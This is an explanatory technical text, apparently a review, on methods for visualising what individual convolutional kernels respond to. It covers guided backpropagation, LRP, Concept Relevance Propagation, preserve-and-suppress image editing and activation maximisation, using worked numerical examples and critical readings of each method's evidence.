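Zeiler and Fergus also checked their deconvolution pictures by sliding a grey square over three test images and recording the total activation of one channel. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the picture. They concluded that this validated their other pictures too, but three images are limited evidence for that. In one image, the most active channel responded to text on a car, while the class probability depended most on the wheel, so a saliency map for the class would have highlighted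 the wrong region for this kernel.

But a grey square removes a region's colour, outline and texture together, so it can confirm where the kernel responds without showing what it responds to there.

Two first-layer kernels applied to a pixel with red 0.8, green 0.2 and no blue are enough to show the problem. One kernel has a weight of 1 for red and −1 for green, and the other has a weight of 0.75 for red and 0 for green.

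| Pixel | Kernel with weights 1 and −1 | Kernel with weights 0.75 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Red 0.8, green 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| Red 0.8, green 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |

Both kernels receive a total contribution of 0.6 from the first pixel, so a map that adds up the colours to give one brightness per pixel, as LRP maps usually do, cannot distinguish them. The first kernel responds to an excess of red over green, and the second to red however much green there is, so they respond differently to the second pixel, which is yellow.

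Keeping the colours separate in the map would solve this case, because each colour has its own number. It wouldn't separate the outline of a tennis ball from its felt, because both are patterns across the same pixel values and neither has its own entry.

Zhuang and colleagues raise the same objection to enlarged channels. Zhang and colleagues describe a saliency map as a mask over one input, which becomes an explanation only when a person looks at it and supplies the reason.

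### Why a sharp picture can mislead

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the recognisable fur, eyes and edges in guided backpropagation and deconvolution pictures can come from the input image. The presence of this detail therefore doesn't show that these methods escape the objection above.

Guided backpropagation can approximately reconstruct the input even when the network has learned nothing. This happens in a network with one convolutional layer with random weights, a ReLU, and class scores that are random combinations of the activations, whichever class score is used.

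A case with two-pixel patches shows why. Let the patch be (1, 0) and the kernels (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two give a positive response, and the average of their weights is (1, 0), which is the patch. A random kernel $w$ responds to a patch $y$ only if its weights lean towards the patch, and everything else about the weights cancels when we average over many kernels:

$$
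\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w^{T}y>0)\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}
$$

The weights have mean zero and standard deviation $c$, and the symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the kernel responds and 0 when it doesn't. Guided backpropagation adds up the responding kernels and never multiplies them by a negative number, so it recovers the patch. The gradient multiplies some by positive numbers and others by negative numbers, which produces noise. Deconvolution also produces noise in this network, because it includes kernels that didn't respond. With max-pooling, however, the switches mostly point to kernels that did respond, so deconvolution recovers the image too.

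The recovery works well because convolutional kernels are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand kernels of 3 × 3 × 3 weights are enough for a close copy of the image. In their experiments, a convolutional layer with 64 kernels recovered the image better than a fully connected layer with 70,000 units.

They then used a trained VGG16 to compare the maps for two randomly chosen classes across 10,000 ImageNet images. The gradient maps differed far more between classes than those from the other two methods. When a tiny alteration made the network label a panda as a "busby", the gradient map changed greatly and the others hardly changed. Guided backpropagation also gave almost the same picture when the convolutional layers were trained but the later layers were random. Nie and colleagues concluded that the trained convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without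 edges, and that guided backpropagation reproduces the rest. This helps explain why its maps survived the randomisation tests in the previous section.

All of these experiments explained class scores. The argument for trained networks also relies on the first fully connected layer, where Nie and colleagues found that the weights of two random neurons had nearly the same distribution. They didn't show that two trained kernels get the same map, and the grass example suggests that deconvolution pictures can be informative about a particular channel. The argument about random weights should still apply to a kernel deep in an untrained network, since that kernel also combines the outputs of many earlier kernels, though only the part of the image inside its receptive field could reappear in the map.

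For a trained kernel, I would therefore trust the location these maps highlight more than the detail they show. A guided backpropagation map for kernel 300 may show felt and a white seam only because the photograph contains them.

### Tracing a class decision through one channel

Achtibat and colleagues proposed Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) to show where a channel matters and what it responds to. CRP combines a map restricted to one channel with a new way of choosing example images.

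To make the map, the method runs ordinary LRP backward from a class score. At the chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero, then continues to the pixels. Suppose the 5 in the small network above were a class score. Tracing it through unit A alone gives the left pixel 6 and the right pixel 2, and tracing it through B alone gives 0 and −3. The ordinary LRP map is the sum of the two, 6 and −1, so it doesn't show that the right pixel supports the score through A and opposes it through B.

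LRP approximately preserves totals, so the sum of a channel's map also measures how much of the class score passed through that channel. In one example, the network identified a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. The ordinary map highlighted the bird's head but didn't show whether the colour or the shape of the eye and a red stripe mattered. CRP divided the relevance among several channels and ranked a dotted texture on the bird's body as most important.

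To find out what a channel responds to, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which its relevance for a class is highest, measured as either the sum or the maximum over positions. They can then crop each image to the receptive field and black out the parts where the channel's map is faint. For one of the woodpecker channels, everything left visible in the examples was red. Comparing several images is more informative than looking at a single map, because if the shapes vary and the colour doesn't, colour is the better guess for what the channel responds to.

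Choosing examples by relevance can also change the description of a kernel. In a version of VGG16, the researchers found several channels that contributed to the class "safe" by responding to a watermark on the photograph. The images that most strongly activated these channels suggested that they responded to white strokes in general, while the images where they had most relevance suggested white strokes in written characters. One of the channels also helped the network to recognise whistles, mops and can openers, whose photographs often had similar watermarks, but the network used it for a puma's whiskers and spider webs too.

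In another example, four channels all activated on buttons and had partly similar activation maps. For "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed. Enlarging these channels would have hidden most of this difference.

CRP can also trace a channel's relevance to channels in the layer below. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a channel labelled "animal on branch" drew on lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. This begins to separate what contributed to one activation, but the analysis applies only to that photograph, and people still have to name the lower channels.

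The main quantitative evidence that it is useful to people is a study with 25 participants per explanation method. The researchers trained one network to rely on a thick black border around the image and another to ignore it, then asked participants whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Explanation shown | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
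| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants who saw integrated gradients did little better than chance but reported the highest confidence. Those who saw CRP rated its explanations the least clear of all the methods. The result is good evidence that CRP helps people detect a known flaw in a class decision. The study didn't test whether they can correctly say what a kernel responds to. Since the CRP group saw both maps and examples, we also can't tell which of the two helped.

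Choosing examples by relevance also makes the explanation less complete for someone who wants to know everything a kernel responds to. For kernel 300, examples chosen by relevance for "golden retriever" would show dogs with balls and leave out the lemons that also activate it. Achtibat and colleagues count it as an advantage that their examples show only the features that are useful for the network's prediction.

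The labels are also a matter of judgement. Achtibat and colleagues say that names such as "red spot" and "black eyes" reflect their subjective reading of the examples. Comparing images can separate two features only if some images contain one without the other. If every round yellow object in the collection is a tennis ball, the masked examples for kernel 300 will all show felt and a white seam, however carefully we choose them.

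## Can the features one kernel uses be separated from the others in the same image region?

If a collection has no round yellow objects without felt, a researcher could make one by editing the felt and the seam out of a photograph of a tennis ball, while checking that kernel 300 stays as active. Zhuang and colleagues automated this kind of editing. Their method changes the pixels to keep the chosen kernel's channel nearly the same while reducing the activity of every other kernel in the layer as much as possible. What remains in the picture should be what the kernel responds to.

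### The preserve-and-suppress loss

The search resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Gradient descent adjusts the pixels in small steps to lower a number called the loss, which here has three terms. Let $X$ be the original image and $F_i$ the channel of the kernel we want to explain, with width $W$ and height $H$. A hat marks the same things for the altered image, and $W_0$ and $H_0$ are the image's own width and height:

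$$
\mathcal{L}_p=\frac{\lVert \hat F_i-F_i\rVert_2}{W H\,\lVert F_i\rVert_2}\qquad
\mathcal{L}_s=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert \hat F_j\rVert_1}{W H\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert F_j\rVert_1}\qquad
\mathcal{L}_r=\frac{\lVert \hat X\rVert_1}{W_0H_0}
$$

The preservation loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ measures how far the kernel's channel has moved from the original. It squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root, so one large error raises the loss more than several small ones with the same total. Both too much and too little activation count as errors, whereas activation maximisation always favours higher activation.

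The suppression loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ adds up the absolute values of the activations of all the other kernels in the layer. It uses absolute values rather than squares because absolute values better tolerate a few large activations, which may be unavoidable if another kernel responds to the same feature.

The pixel loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ pulls every pixel value towards zero. Convolutions filter out a lot of faint noise, so without this term many noisy images would do equally well.

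The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_p+\alpha\mathcal{L}_s+\beta\mathcal{L}_r$. Zhuang and colleagues set both coefficients to 1, but this doesn't weight the terms equally. The preservation loss is the kernel's error as a fraction of its original activation, divided by $WH$, which is 196 in the last block of VGG16, so wiping out the activation there adds only 1/196 to the loss. The pixel loss is an average over the image's pixels, and for a typical photograph it is far larger than that. Minimising the total as written would therefore favour an almost blank image for kernels in that block. The published results aren't blank, so either the code scaled the terms differently or the search stopped well before the lowest possible loss.

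Zhuang and colleagues state that the method assumes every irrelevant feature excites at least one other kernel in the same layer. If another kernel in the last block responds to felt, removing the felt lowers that kernel's activation without affecting kernel 300. If no other kernel responds to felt, the suppression loss does not favor removing it, and only the pixel loss can.

### What happened in VGG16

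Zhuang and colleagues randomly picked four kernels from the last convolutional layer of each of VGG16's five blocks, for a total of 20 of the network's 4,224 kernels. They ran the search on 180 random ImageNet images per kernel and compared the results with pictures from guided backpropagation, deconvolution and LRP, which they fed back into the network as input images.

In each cell below, the first number is the similarity between the kernel's new and original channels (1 means identical), and the second is the mean squared activation of all the other kernels (lower is better).

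| Block | Preserve and suppress | Guided backpropagation | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 / 0.25 | 0.21 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.43 / 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.92 / 0.55 | 0.14 / 1.51 | 0.54 / 2.24 | 0.18 / 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.83 / 0.34 | 0.22 / 2.88 | 0.45 / 4.25 | 0.14 / 1.51 |
| 4 | 0.77 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 1.67 | 0.20 / 2.10 | 0.17 / 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.79 / 0.07 | 0.14 / 0.39 | 0.11 / 0.39 | 0.14 / 0.27 |

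The new method preserved the kernel's channel far better than the others in every block. On suppression, LRP beat it in Block 1 and nearly tied with it in Block 2, so the new method's advantage is clear only from Block 3 onward.

Zhuang and colleagues take the low value of 0.07 in the last two blocks as a sign that kernels there respond to more distinct things, while kernels in the middle layers overlap. This is plausible for Block 4, since the other methods' values all stay above 1. In Block 5 the other methods' values are also low, so the activations in that layer may simply be smaller. The standard deviation in both blocks is 0.46, more than six times the mean, so the other kernels must have stayed far more active than average on some images. The table also omits the unaltered photographs, so we can't tell how much of the other kernels' activity the method removed.

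They also ran the search with one term missing:

| Terms used | Similarity of the chosen kernel's channel | Activation of the other kernels |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Without the pixel loss | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Without the suppression loss | 0.89 | 2.66 |

Dropping the suppression loss makes the chosen channel slightly easier to preserve, but the other kernels become about ten times as active. The pixel loss affects both scores much less.

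Two kernels had almost identical channels on one photograph, so enlarging those channels would give the same explanation for both. The preserve-and-suppress images showed a completely different colour for each kernel, while the other three methods gave roughly similar pictures for both. Each kernel kept its colour when Zhuang and colleagues repeated the search on other photographs and on a synthetic image containing nearly every colour.

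Another kernel was active on the red, orange and yellow parts of the synthetic image. The new method and deconvolution both left orange in every picture, LRP left a changing mix of colours, and guided backpropagation left purple. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the kernel responds specifically to orange, the colour that the active regions have in common. But orange may be only part of what the kernel responds to, because it was also active on red and yellow. Testing it on a plain red image would have been a simple way to check.

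### Why the scores are weak evidence

The comparison is unfair because the search minimises nearly the same two quantities that the scores measure, while the other three methods were designed to make pictures for people to look at. A deconvolution picture could show exactly the right pattern but score badly when fed back into the network because its brightness is wrong. The ablation supports this concern, because without the suppression loss, the new method's suppression score falls within the range of the other methods' scores.

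The scores show that the search can find images that keep one kernel active and suppress most of the others, but not that what remains in those images was in the original photograph, or that a person would describe the kernel correctly after seeing them.

Zhuang and colleagues argue that nobody has a ground truth for what a kernel responds to, so they look for consistent results across images. They are right about deep kernels, but one of their examples is a first-layer kernel that they say responds purely to green, and its 27 weights are a ground truth. Comparing the altered image with those weights would have been a better test than any in the paper.

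### An edge that was not in the picture

The method can go wrong even when its assumption holds, as an example with a two-pixel image and a layer of two kernels shows. The "left" kernel has weights (1, 0), so its activation is the brightness of the left pixel. The "sum" kernel has weights (1, 1), so it adds the two pixels. VGG16 works on pixel values with the average colour subtracted, so 0 can stand for average brightness, 1 for a lighter pixel and −1 for a darker one. The original image is (1, 1), a plain light patch, which gives activations of 1 for the left kernel and 2 for the sum kernel.

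Suppose we want to explain the left kernel. Keeping its activation at 1 fixes the left pixel at 1. The right pixel must then be −1 or lower to bring the sum kernel's activation to zero. The pixel loss penalizes distance from zero, so the result is (1, −1).

This is a light-to-dark edge. The original image had no edge, and the left kernel ignores the right pixel, yet anyone who looked at the result would think the kernel detects edges. A correct explanation would be (1, 0), with the irrelevant pixel returned to average.

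Whether the search prefers the edge depends on the coefficients. These are the losses when both are 1:

| Image | Left kernel | Sum kernel | Preservation loss | Suppression loss | Pixel loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), unaltered | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0), correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, −1), edge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0), blank | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

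The correct image, the edge and the blank image all tie. If we halve the weight of the pixel loss, the edge wins with a total loss of 0.5, against 0.75 for the correct image. If we halve the weight of the suppression loss instead, the correct image wins with 0.75, against 1 for the edge. We can't tell from the original image which weights to use.

The method's assumption holds here, because the irrelevant right pixel excites another kernel. But the relevant left pixel excites that other kernel too, so the search can't remove the left pixel. Instead, it silences the sum kernel by adding something that inhibits it. The loss allows this because the original image enters the formulas only through its channels, and the altered image can contain anything that produces the right activations.

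Testing more images wouldn't reveal the mistake either. Whenever the left pixel has a positive value $a$, preserving the left kernel and silencing the sum kernel gives $(a,-a)$, so every such image would produce an edge.

Explaining the sum kernel the same way means keeping its activation at 2 while the left kernel's activation drops to 0, which gives (0, 2). This picture leaves out the left pixel, although the sum kernel is as sensitive to it as to the right one. The pictures for the two kernels, (1, −1) and (0, 2), look like opposites, even though both kernels respond to the left pixel.

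The pair of kernels with different colours could be a milder case of this. If two kernels both respond to orange, one leaning towards red and the other towards yellow, the method might show them as a red kernel and a yellow kernel. I think the colours reflect a real difference between the kernels, but the method probably exaggerates it.

Silencing the rest of the layer therefore shows what sets a kernel apart from its neighbours, which isn't the same as what it responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes an earlier version of the idea that was meant to show such differences. An image made to excite a classifier's "hartebeest" output is likely to excite "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike. To avoid this, researchers can maximise the "hartebeest" activation relative to the rest of its layer, which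 gives an image of what is unique about a hartebeest. But a network may also recognise hartebeest by features they share with impala, and such an image would tend to leave those out.

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a similar approach to control groups of neurons in a living monkey's visual cortex. Some of the images they made were meant to excite one recording site while keeping its neighbours at baseline. The control was imperfect but far better than any achieved before. Added content was harmless in that experiment because the aim was to control the neurons rather than to explain them.

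Neurons also often go quiet because of something in the image, rather than because something is missing. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of monkey visual neurons, cites recent evidence that particular features actively suppress many of these cells. It therefore searches 1.2 million photographs for the images that should suppress each neuron most, as well as those that should excite it most. Kernels have negative weights, so a feature can also suppress a kernel's response in a convolutional network.

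### Many images, one activation map

When Zhuang and colleagues varied the weight of the pixel loss, they got several visibly different images from the same photograph, all of which produced almost the same channel for the chosen kernel. The images were similar in some ways, but there was no reason to prefer any one of them as the explanation.

An image can be changed in many ways without changing the activations of a layer in the last block, because it contains more values than the layer produces. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, while one kernel in that layer produces only 196 activations and all 512 together produce 100,352. Silencing a kernel is also a loose requirement, because the ReLU outputs zero for any value at or below zero.

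Zhuang and colleagues point out that this is good for a classifier, which has to recognise objects that look different from one photograph to the next. They leave open the question it raises for interpretation, which is whether the kernel responds to all or only part of the visual information left in an altered image.

Their loss can't separate the features a kernel uses from the others in the same image region. All the candidate images preserve the channel, so the preservation term can't distinguish between them. The other two terms favour images that activate neighbouring kernels less or have smaller pixel values, but neither property is evidence about what the chosen kernel responds to.

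We could compare different images that give a kernel the same activation and look for what they share. In the two-pixel example, (1, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 5) all give the left kernel an activation of 1, and they share only the left pixel, which is the one the kernel uses. This works only if the images vary freely in everything the kernel ignores. Images found with a strong suppression loss would all contain the dark right pixel, so we would wrongly conclude that the kernel uses it too.

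### Keeping the edit close to the photograph

A more cautious search can remove things from the image but not add them. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) look for a mask that keeps part of the image and blurs the rest. Among masks that keep a fixed share of the image, such as 10%, they find the one that gives the highest output. They repeat this for several shares and choose the smallest mask whose output reaches a threshold, such as the output for the whole image. The output can be a class score or an internal activation, so the method could be applied to kernel 300, although they used it to explain class scores in their own experiments.

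In the two-pixel example, a mask that fades pixels towards average brightness would keep the left pixel and produce (1, 0), the correct explanation, and could never produce the edge. But a mask, like a grey square, keeps or removes the tennis ball's colour and outline together, and these are the features we want to separate. Changing pixels freely can separate them, but it risks adding something that wasn't in the image.

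Fong and colleagues also restrict their masks to smooth shapes, because an unrestricted search usually finds adversarial patterns, small changes that affect the network but mean nothing to a person. Zhuang and colleagues' search is far less restricted than a search over masks, and only the pixel loss discourages such patterns.

Masks can cover channels instead of pixels. In one example from InceptionV1, Fong and colleagues kept 25 of a layer's 528 channels, and the class score was at least as high as before. The mask identifies channels that are enough to support a class, but it doesn't explain what any of them responds to. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) extends the work on image masks by drawing them with a small neural network, but the goal is still to explain the classifier's prediction.

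As of October 2026, no later method seems to build directly on the preserve-and-suppress loss. Several do explain a unit by editing a real photograph, but they also limit how far the edit departs from the original, which the loss does not. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) raises a unit's activation while penalising distance from the original image. The result depends heavily on where that distance is measured. Penalising pixel changes left only faint patterns spread over the picture. Measuring the distance in a deep layer allowed invented content, because deep layers are insensitive to many differences between images. Measuring it in an early layer worked best, and mostly exaggerated details that were already there.

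Even then, the method could add things that weren't in the original image. When the researchers raised the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph, the iguana changed in ways that could make someone think the network had seen a school bus in it. They therefore suggest showing the changes only where a saliency map indicates that the original image excited the unit. In a test where people picked which of two new images would excite a unit, those who saw accentuated images were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 55.9% for those who saw the images that most excited the unit and 50.3% for those who saw no explanation. The standard errors are about five points, so this is weak evidence of an advantage for accentuated images.

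Comparing two edited versions of a photograph can be more informative than looking at one. *DiG-IN* (2023) edits a photograph to raise or lower one unit's activation, using an image generator to keep the results realistic. In a photograph of a fiddler crab, raising one unit's activation added sand to the background and lowering it removed the sand, with little change to the crab. This is good evidence that the unit responds to sand rather than crabs, but sand and crab mostly occupy different parts of the picture. Separating the colour of a tennis ball from its outline would be a harder test because both are in the same region.

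*Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) compares pairs of photographs instead of editing them. It applies when a neuron responds most strongly to one category of object but also responds strongly to an image from outside that category. The method finds the most similar image within the category, where similarity gives more weight to the network features that best predict the neuron's response. The features the two images share are candidates for what excites the neuron. This method can't introduce anything artificial, but it again depends on the collection containing the right photographs.

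Another approach is to prune the network and leave the image unchanged. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) removes connections between channels while trying to preserve the response of the unit under study. For kernel 300, this might leave a few earlier channels that it depends on, some perhaps responding to yellow and others to curved outlines. That would separate features that share the same pixels, if someone could first explain what those earlier channels respond to.

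## What does the image that most excites a kernel tell us about it?

Activation maximisation starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step until the chosen kernel is as active as possible. It can therefore reveal responses to things nobody has photographed, which photographs can't. Applied to kernel 300, it might produce a round yellow shape with no felt, seam or dog.

### Climbing from noise

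Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wrote the task as an optimisation problem. Here $h(x)$ is the unit's activation for the image $x$, taken before the nonlinearity:

$$
x^*=\underset{\lVert x\rVert=\rho}{\arg\max}\;h(x)
$$

The condition $\lVert x\rVert=\rho$ fixes the norm of the image, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without such a limit, the search might never end, because raising an image's contrast often raises the activation.

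The search uses the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, just as a saliency map does. But instead of displaying the gradient, it adds a small multiple of it to the image, computes the gradient again for the new image, and repeats:

$$
x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial h(x)}{\partial x}
$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The rule is still in use, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) states it in the same form.

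The edge kernel from the first section is a simple case because, before its ReLU, its gradient always equals its weights, which are −1 for each pixel in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Suppose one row of the noise starts as 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. After 50 steps of size 0.1, the row is −4.6, 0.7 and 5.5. Scaling the pixel values back to a fixed overall size brings the middle one closer to 0, so the image looks much like the kernel's own weights. Erhan and colleagues point out that this holds for the whole first layer, where the best image of a given overall size is proportional to the weights.

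A different limit, requiring every pixel to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white), gives a less informative image that shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. The best image then has a black left column, a white right column and a middle column of any brightness. Changing the three right-hand weights from 1, 1, 1 to 0.1, 1, 5 would not change it, because each pixel goes to its limit however small its weight is.

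For a deeper unit, the gradient changes as the image changes, and the search may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Erhan and colleagues were surprised by how little this mattered. They ran the search from nine random starts for units in the third layer of networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern and nearly the same activation. When fed back into the network, each pattern mostly excited its own unit. But these networks weren't convolutional, and their images were at most 28 pixels wide, so the experiment is weak evidence that a kernel deep in VGG16 has a single peak.

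### One position or the whole channel

Kernel 300 has 196 activations, so the search needs to know which of them to raise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, distinguish two objectives for a kernel. Writing $a_{ij}$ for its activation at row $i$ and column $j$, they are:

$$
\max_x\; a_{ij}(x)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_x\;\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}(x)
$$

When the search maximizes the kernel's activation at one position, it can only change pixels inside one receptive field, so the pattern appears once. When it maximizes the total activation across all positions, called the channel objective, every extra copy of the pattern raises the total, so the picture tends to fill with repeats. Olah and colleagues used the channel objective for most of their pictures of InceptionV1.

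Repetition can also affect pictures of class scores. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) describes images for "ostrich" with several heads and no bodies. At each step, the gradient both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and starts new ones, and the search can't separate the two. So a picture of kernel 300 covered in yellow discs wouldn't mean that the kernel responds best to many discs, since the objective alone could explain the repetition.

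### Why the raw result looks like noise

Olah and colleagues report that in a deep convolutional network, the plain search produces an image dominated by fine, meaningless texture instead of yellow discs. The network responds strongly to this texture. Some of what the unit detects may appear after many steps, but the texture obscures it. Olah and colleagues link the texture to adversarial patterns, the same problem that led Fong and colleagues to use smooth masks.

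They don't fully understand the cause, but they suspect layers that skip positions. Suppose a one-dimensional kernel of width 3 moves two pixels at a time. Its first position covers pixels 1 to 3, its second 3 to 5 and its third 5 to 7. If all its weights are 1, the gradient of its total activation across the seven pixels is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, because pixels 3 and 5 each count twice. Every step of the search therefore adds faint stripes caused by the spacing of the positions. In two dimensions the stripes become a checkerboard. Max-pooling adds to the unevenness by sending the gradient to only one position in each 2 × 2 square.

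### What each remedy assumes

Most later work on activation maximisation is about keeping this texture out. Each method adds an assumption about what a meaningful image looks like.

The most direct remedy subtracts a penalty $R(x)$ from the activation and maximises $h(x)-R(x)$. A common penalty, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. If it sums the squared differences, a sharp change from black to white adds 1 to the penalty, while the same change spread over four equal steps adds 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both methods treat fine detail as noise, and Olah and colleagues note that they also discourage real edges. For a kernel that responds to fine stripes, the resulting image would look washed out.

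Another remedy shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step. A checkerboard that excites the kernel in one position may inhibit it after a shift of one pixel, so its average effect is small, while a tennis ball still excites the kernel after the shift. This assumes that the kernel still responds to what it really detects after small movements. In Olah and colleagues' recipe, the search runs for 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of up to 5% in size, followed by a second shift of up to 8 pixels.

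The recipe also changes how the search represents the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Photographs have most of their energy in the broad waves. Olah and colleagues adjust the waves instead of the pixels, and scale them so that a typical photograph would have equal energy at every frequency. Each step of the search then changes the broad waves more than the fine ones. Olah and colleagues also separate the colours, which tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

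This last change affects only which of many peaks the search climbs and how fast, not how strongly any image activates the kernel. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether it helped by speeding up the search or by steering it towards different peaks. They found that results kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so their published pictures show where a search stopped, which may be well short of any maximum.

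*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) builds on the same representation. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. The paper's method, MACO, holds the magnitudes constant and searches only over the phases. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that MACO produces better pictures than the earlier wave-based method, both by eye and by numerical measures, and that it works on large recent networks.

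MACO assumes that an image with natural magnitudes will look natural. The constraint keeps fine texture from dominating, since the fine waves can't grow strong. But natural magnitudes with random phases give a cloudy pattern that resembles no photograph, so the constraint still admits many unnatural images. It also excludes some natural images. A kernel that responds to picket fences might be most active when a few waves hold nearly all the image's energy, but MACO can't move energy into those waves.

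### Borrowing an image generator

Learned image generators make the strongest assumption. A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, and the search adjusts the list instead of the pixels. The pictures look like photographs because the generator learned from photographs, but Olah and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to know which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. If every tennis ball in the generator's training set had felt, its picture for kernel 300 would probably have felt too, even if the kernel didn't respond to felt. Photographs have the same weakness, which activation maximisation was supposed to avoid.

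*DEXTER* (2025) searches for words to put in a prompt. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, turns the prompt into an image, which the classifier under study then processes. The search adjusts the words to raise a hidden unit's activation or, for a class, the logarithm of its probability. Stable Diffusion stays unchanged throughout.

A prompt can separate features that share the same pixels, which a mask over the image can't do. For example, "smooth yellow ball" and "tennis ball" describe balls with the same outline, but only the tennis ball has felt. However, the search selects the prompt with the highest activation, which may not be the most specific one. If Stable Diffusion draws rounder or brighter balls for "tennis ball", that prompt could produce the highest activation even if kernel 300 doesn't respond to felt. The method also works only if a few words can describe what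 the kernel detects, which is doubtful for many of the textures and curves in a network's middle layers.

Olah and colleagues arrange all these remedies on a scale, from an unconstrained search, which finds adversarial texture, to one that only chooses among photographs. Moving towards photographs makes the result easier to recognise but more likely to include things that merely accompany the feature. Researchers can't work out from the network alone where on the scale to stop.

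### More than one picture per kernel

Even a clean picture of a lemon would leave out the tennis balls. Nguyen and colleagues call the different kinds of image that excite a unit its facets, and they try to draw each facet separately by changing where the search starts. For a unit in a hidden convolutional layer of a network much like AlexNet, the procedure is:

1. Take 50,000 photographs and keep the 1,000 images, or patches the size of the receptive field, that most excite the unit.
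2. Describe each one by the activations of all the layer's channels at the relevant position. In the third convolutional layer, this gives a list of 384 numbers.
3. Compress the lists to two numbers each, so that similar images lie close together on a map, and divide the map into clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximisation from each average instead of from noise.

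For the class "bell pepper", ten clusters gave separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, of single peppers and groups, and of peppers on a cutting board. Hidden units in the first two layers showed no clear facets. From the third layer on, the pictures for a single unit differed more and more, at first in rotation or colour and, in later layers, in the kind of object. This is some reason to doubt that Erhan and colleagues' single peak applies to deep convolutional networks, although different starting points can also make the final pictures differ.

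The researcher chooses the number of clusters, so the procedure will divide even a uniform set of images into that many facets. It also can't start from a facet that is missing from the photographs.

Olah and colleagues get variety without photographs. They optimise several images together and add a term that rewards them for being different. For each image $a$, they compute a table $G_a$ that records how strongly each pair of the layer's channels is active at the same positions, wherever in the image those positions are. The extra term is highest when the tables have little in common:

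$$
G_{ij}=\sum_{x,y}\text{layer}[x,y,i]\cdot\text{layer}[x,y,j]\qquad\qquad
C=-\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \operatorname{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \operatorname{vec}(G_b)\rVert}
$$

The symbol vec means the table is written as one long list. In one case, this term corrected a plausible mistake. A single optimised image for a channel in InceptionV1 contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. With the extra term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had fur. Photographs that excited the channel, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture, supported "fur" as the better description.

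If the search varied everything else, whatever the images share is a good candidate for what makes the kernel respond strongly. Olah and colleagues admit that pushing the images to differ can also add unrelated details, such as eyes. For some channels, the images share nothing obvious, a problem that a later section discusses. One channel's images showed cats, foxes and cars.

### What a peak says about the slope

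All of these methods look for images that produce very high activations, but most images activate a kernel far below its maximum. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked what someone can predict about the rest of a function if they know only its extremes.

Imagine a ball whose colour varies from grey ($x=0$) to fully yellow ($x=1$), and two kernels that respond to it as follows:

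$$
f(x)=0.12x+1.76\max(0,x-0.5)\qquad\qquad g(x)=1.88x-1.76\max(0,x-0.5)
$$

Both activations keep rising from 0 for the grey ball to 1 for the yellow one, so activation maximisation gives the same picture for both, a fully yellow ball. But for a ball halfway between grey and yellow, the first kernel's activation, $f$, is only 0.06, while the second's, $g$, is 0.94.

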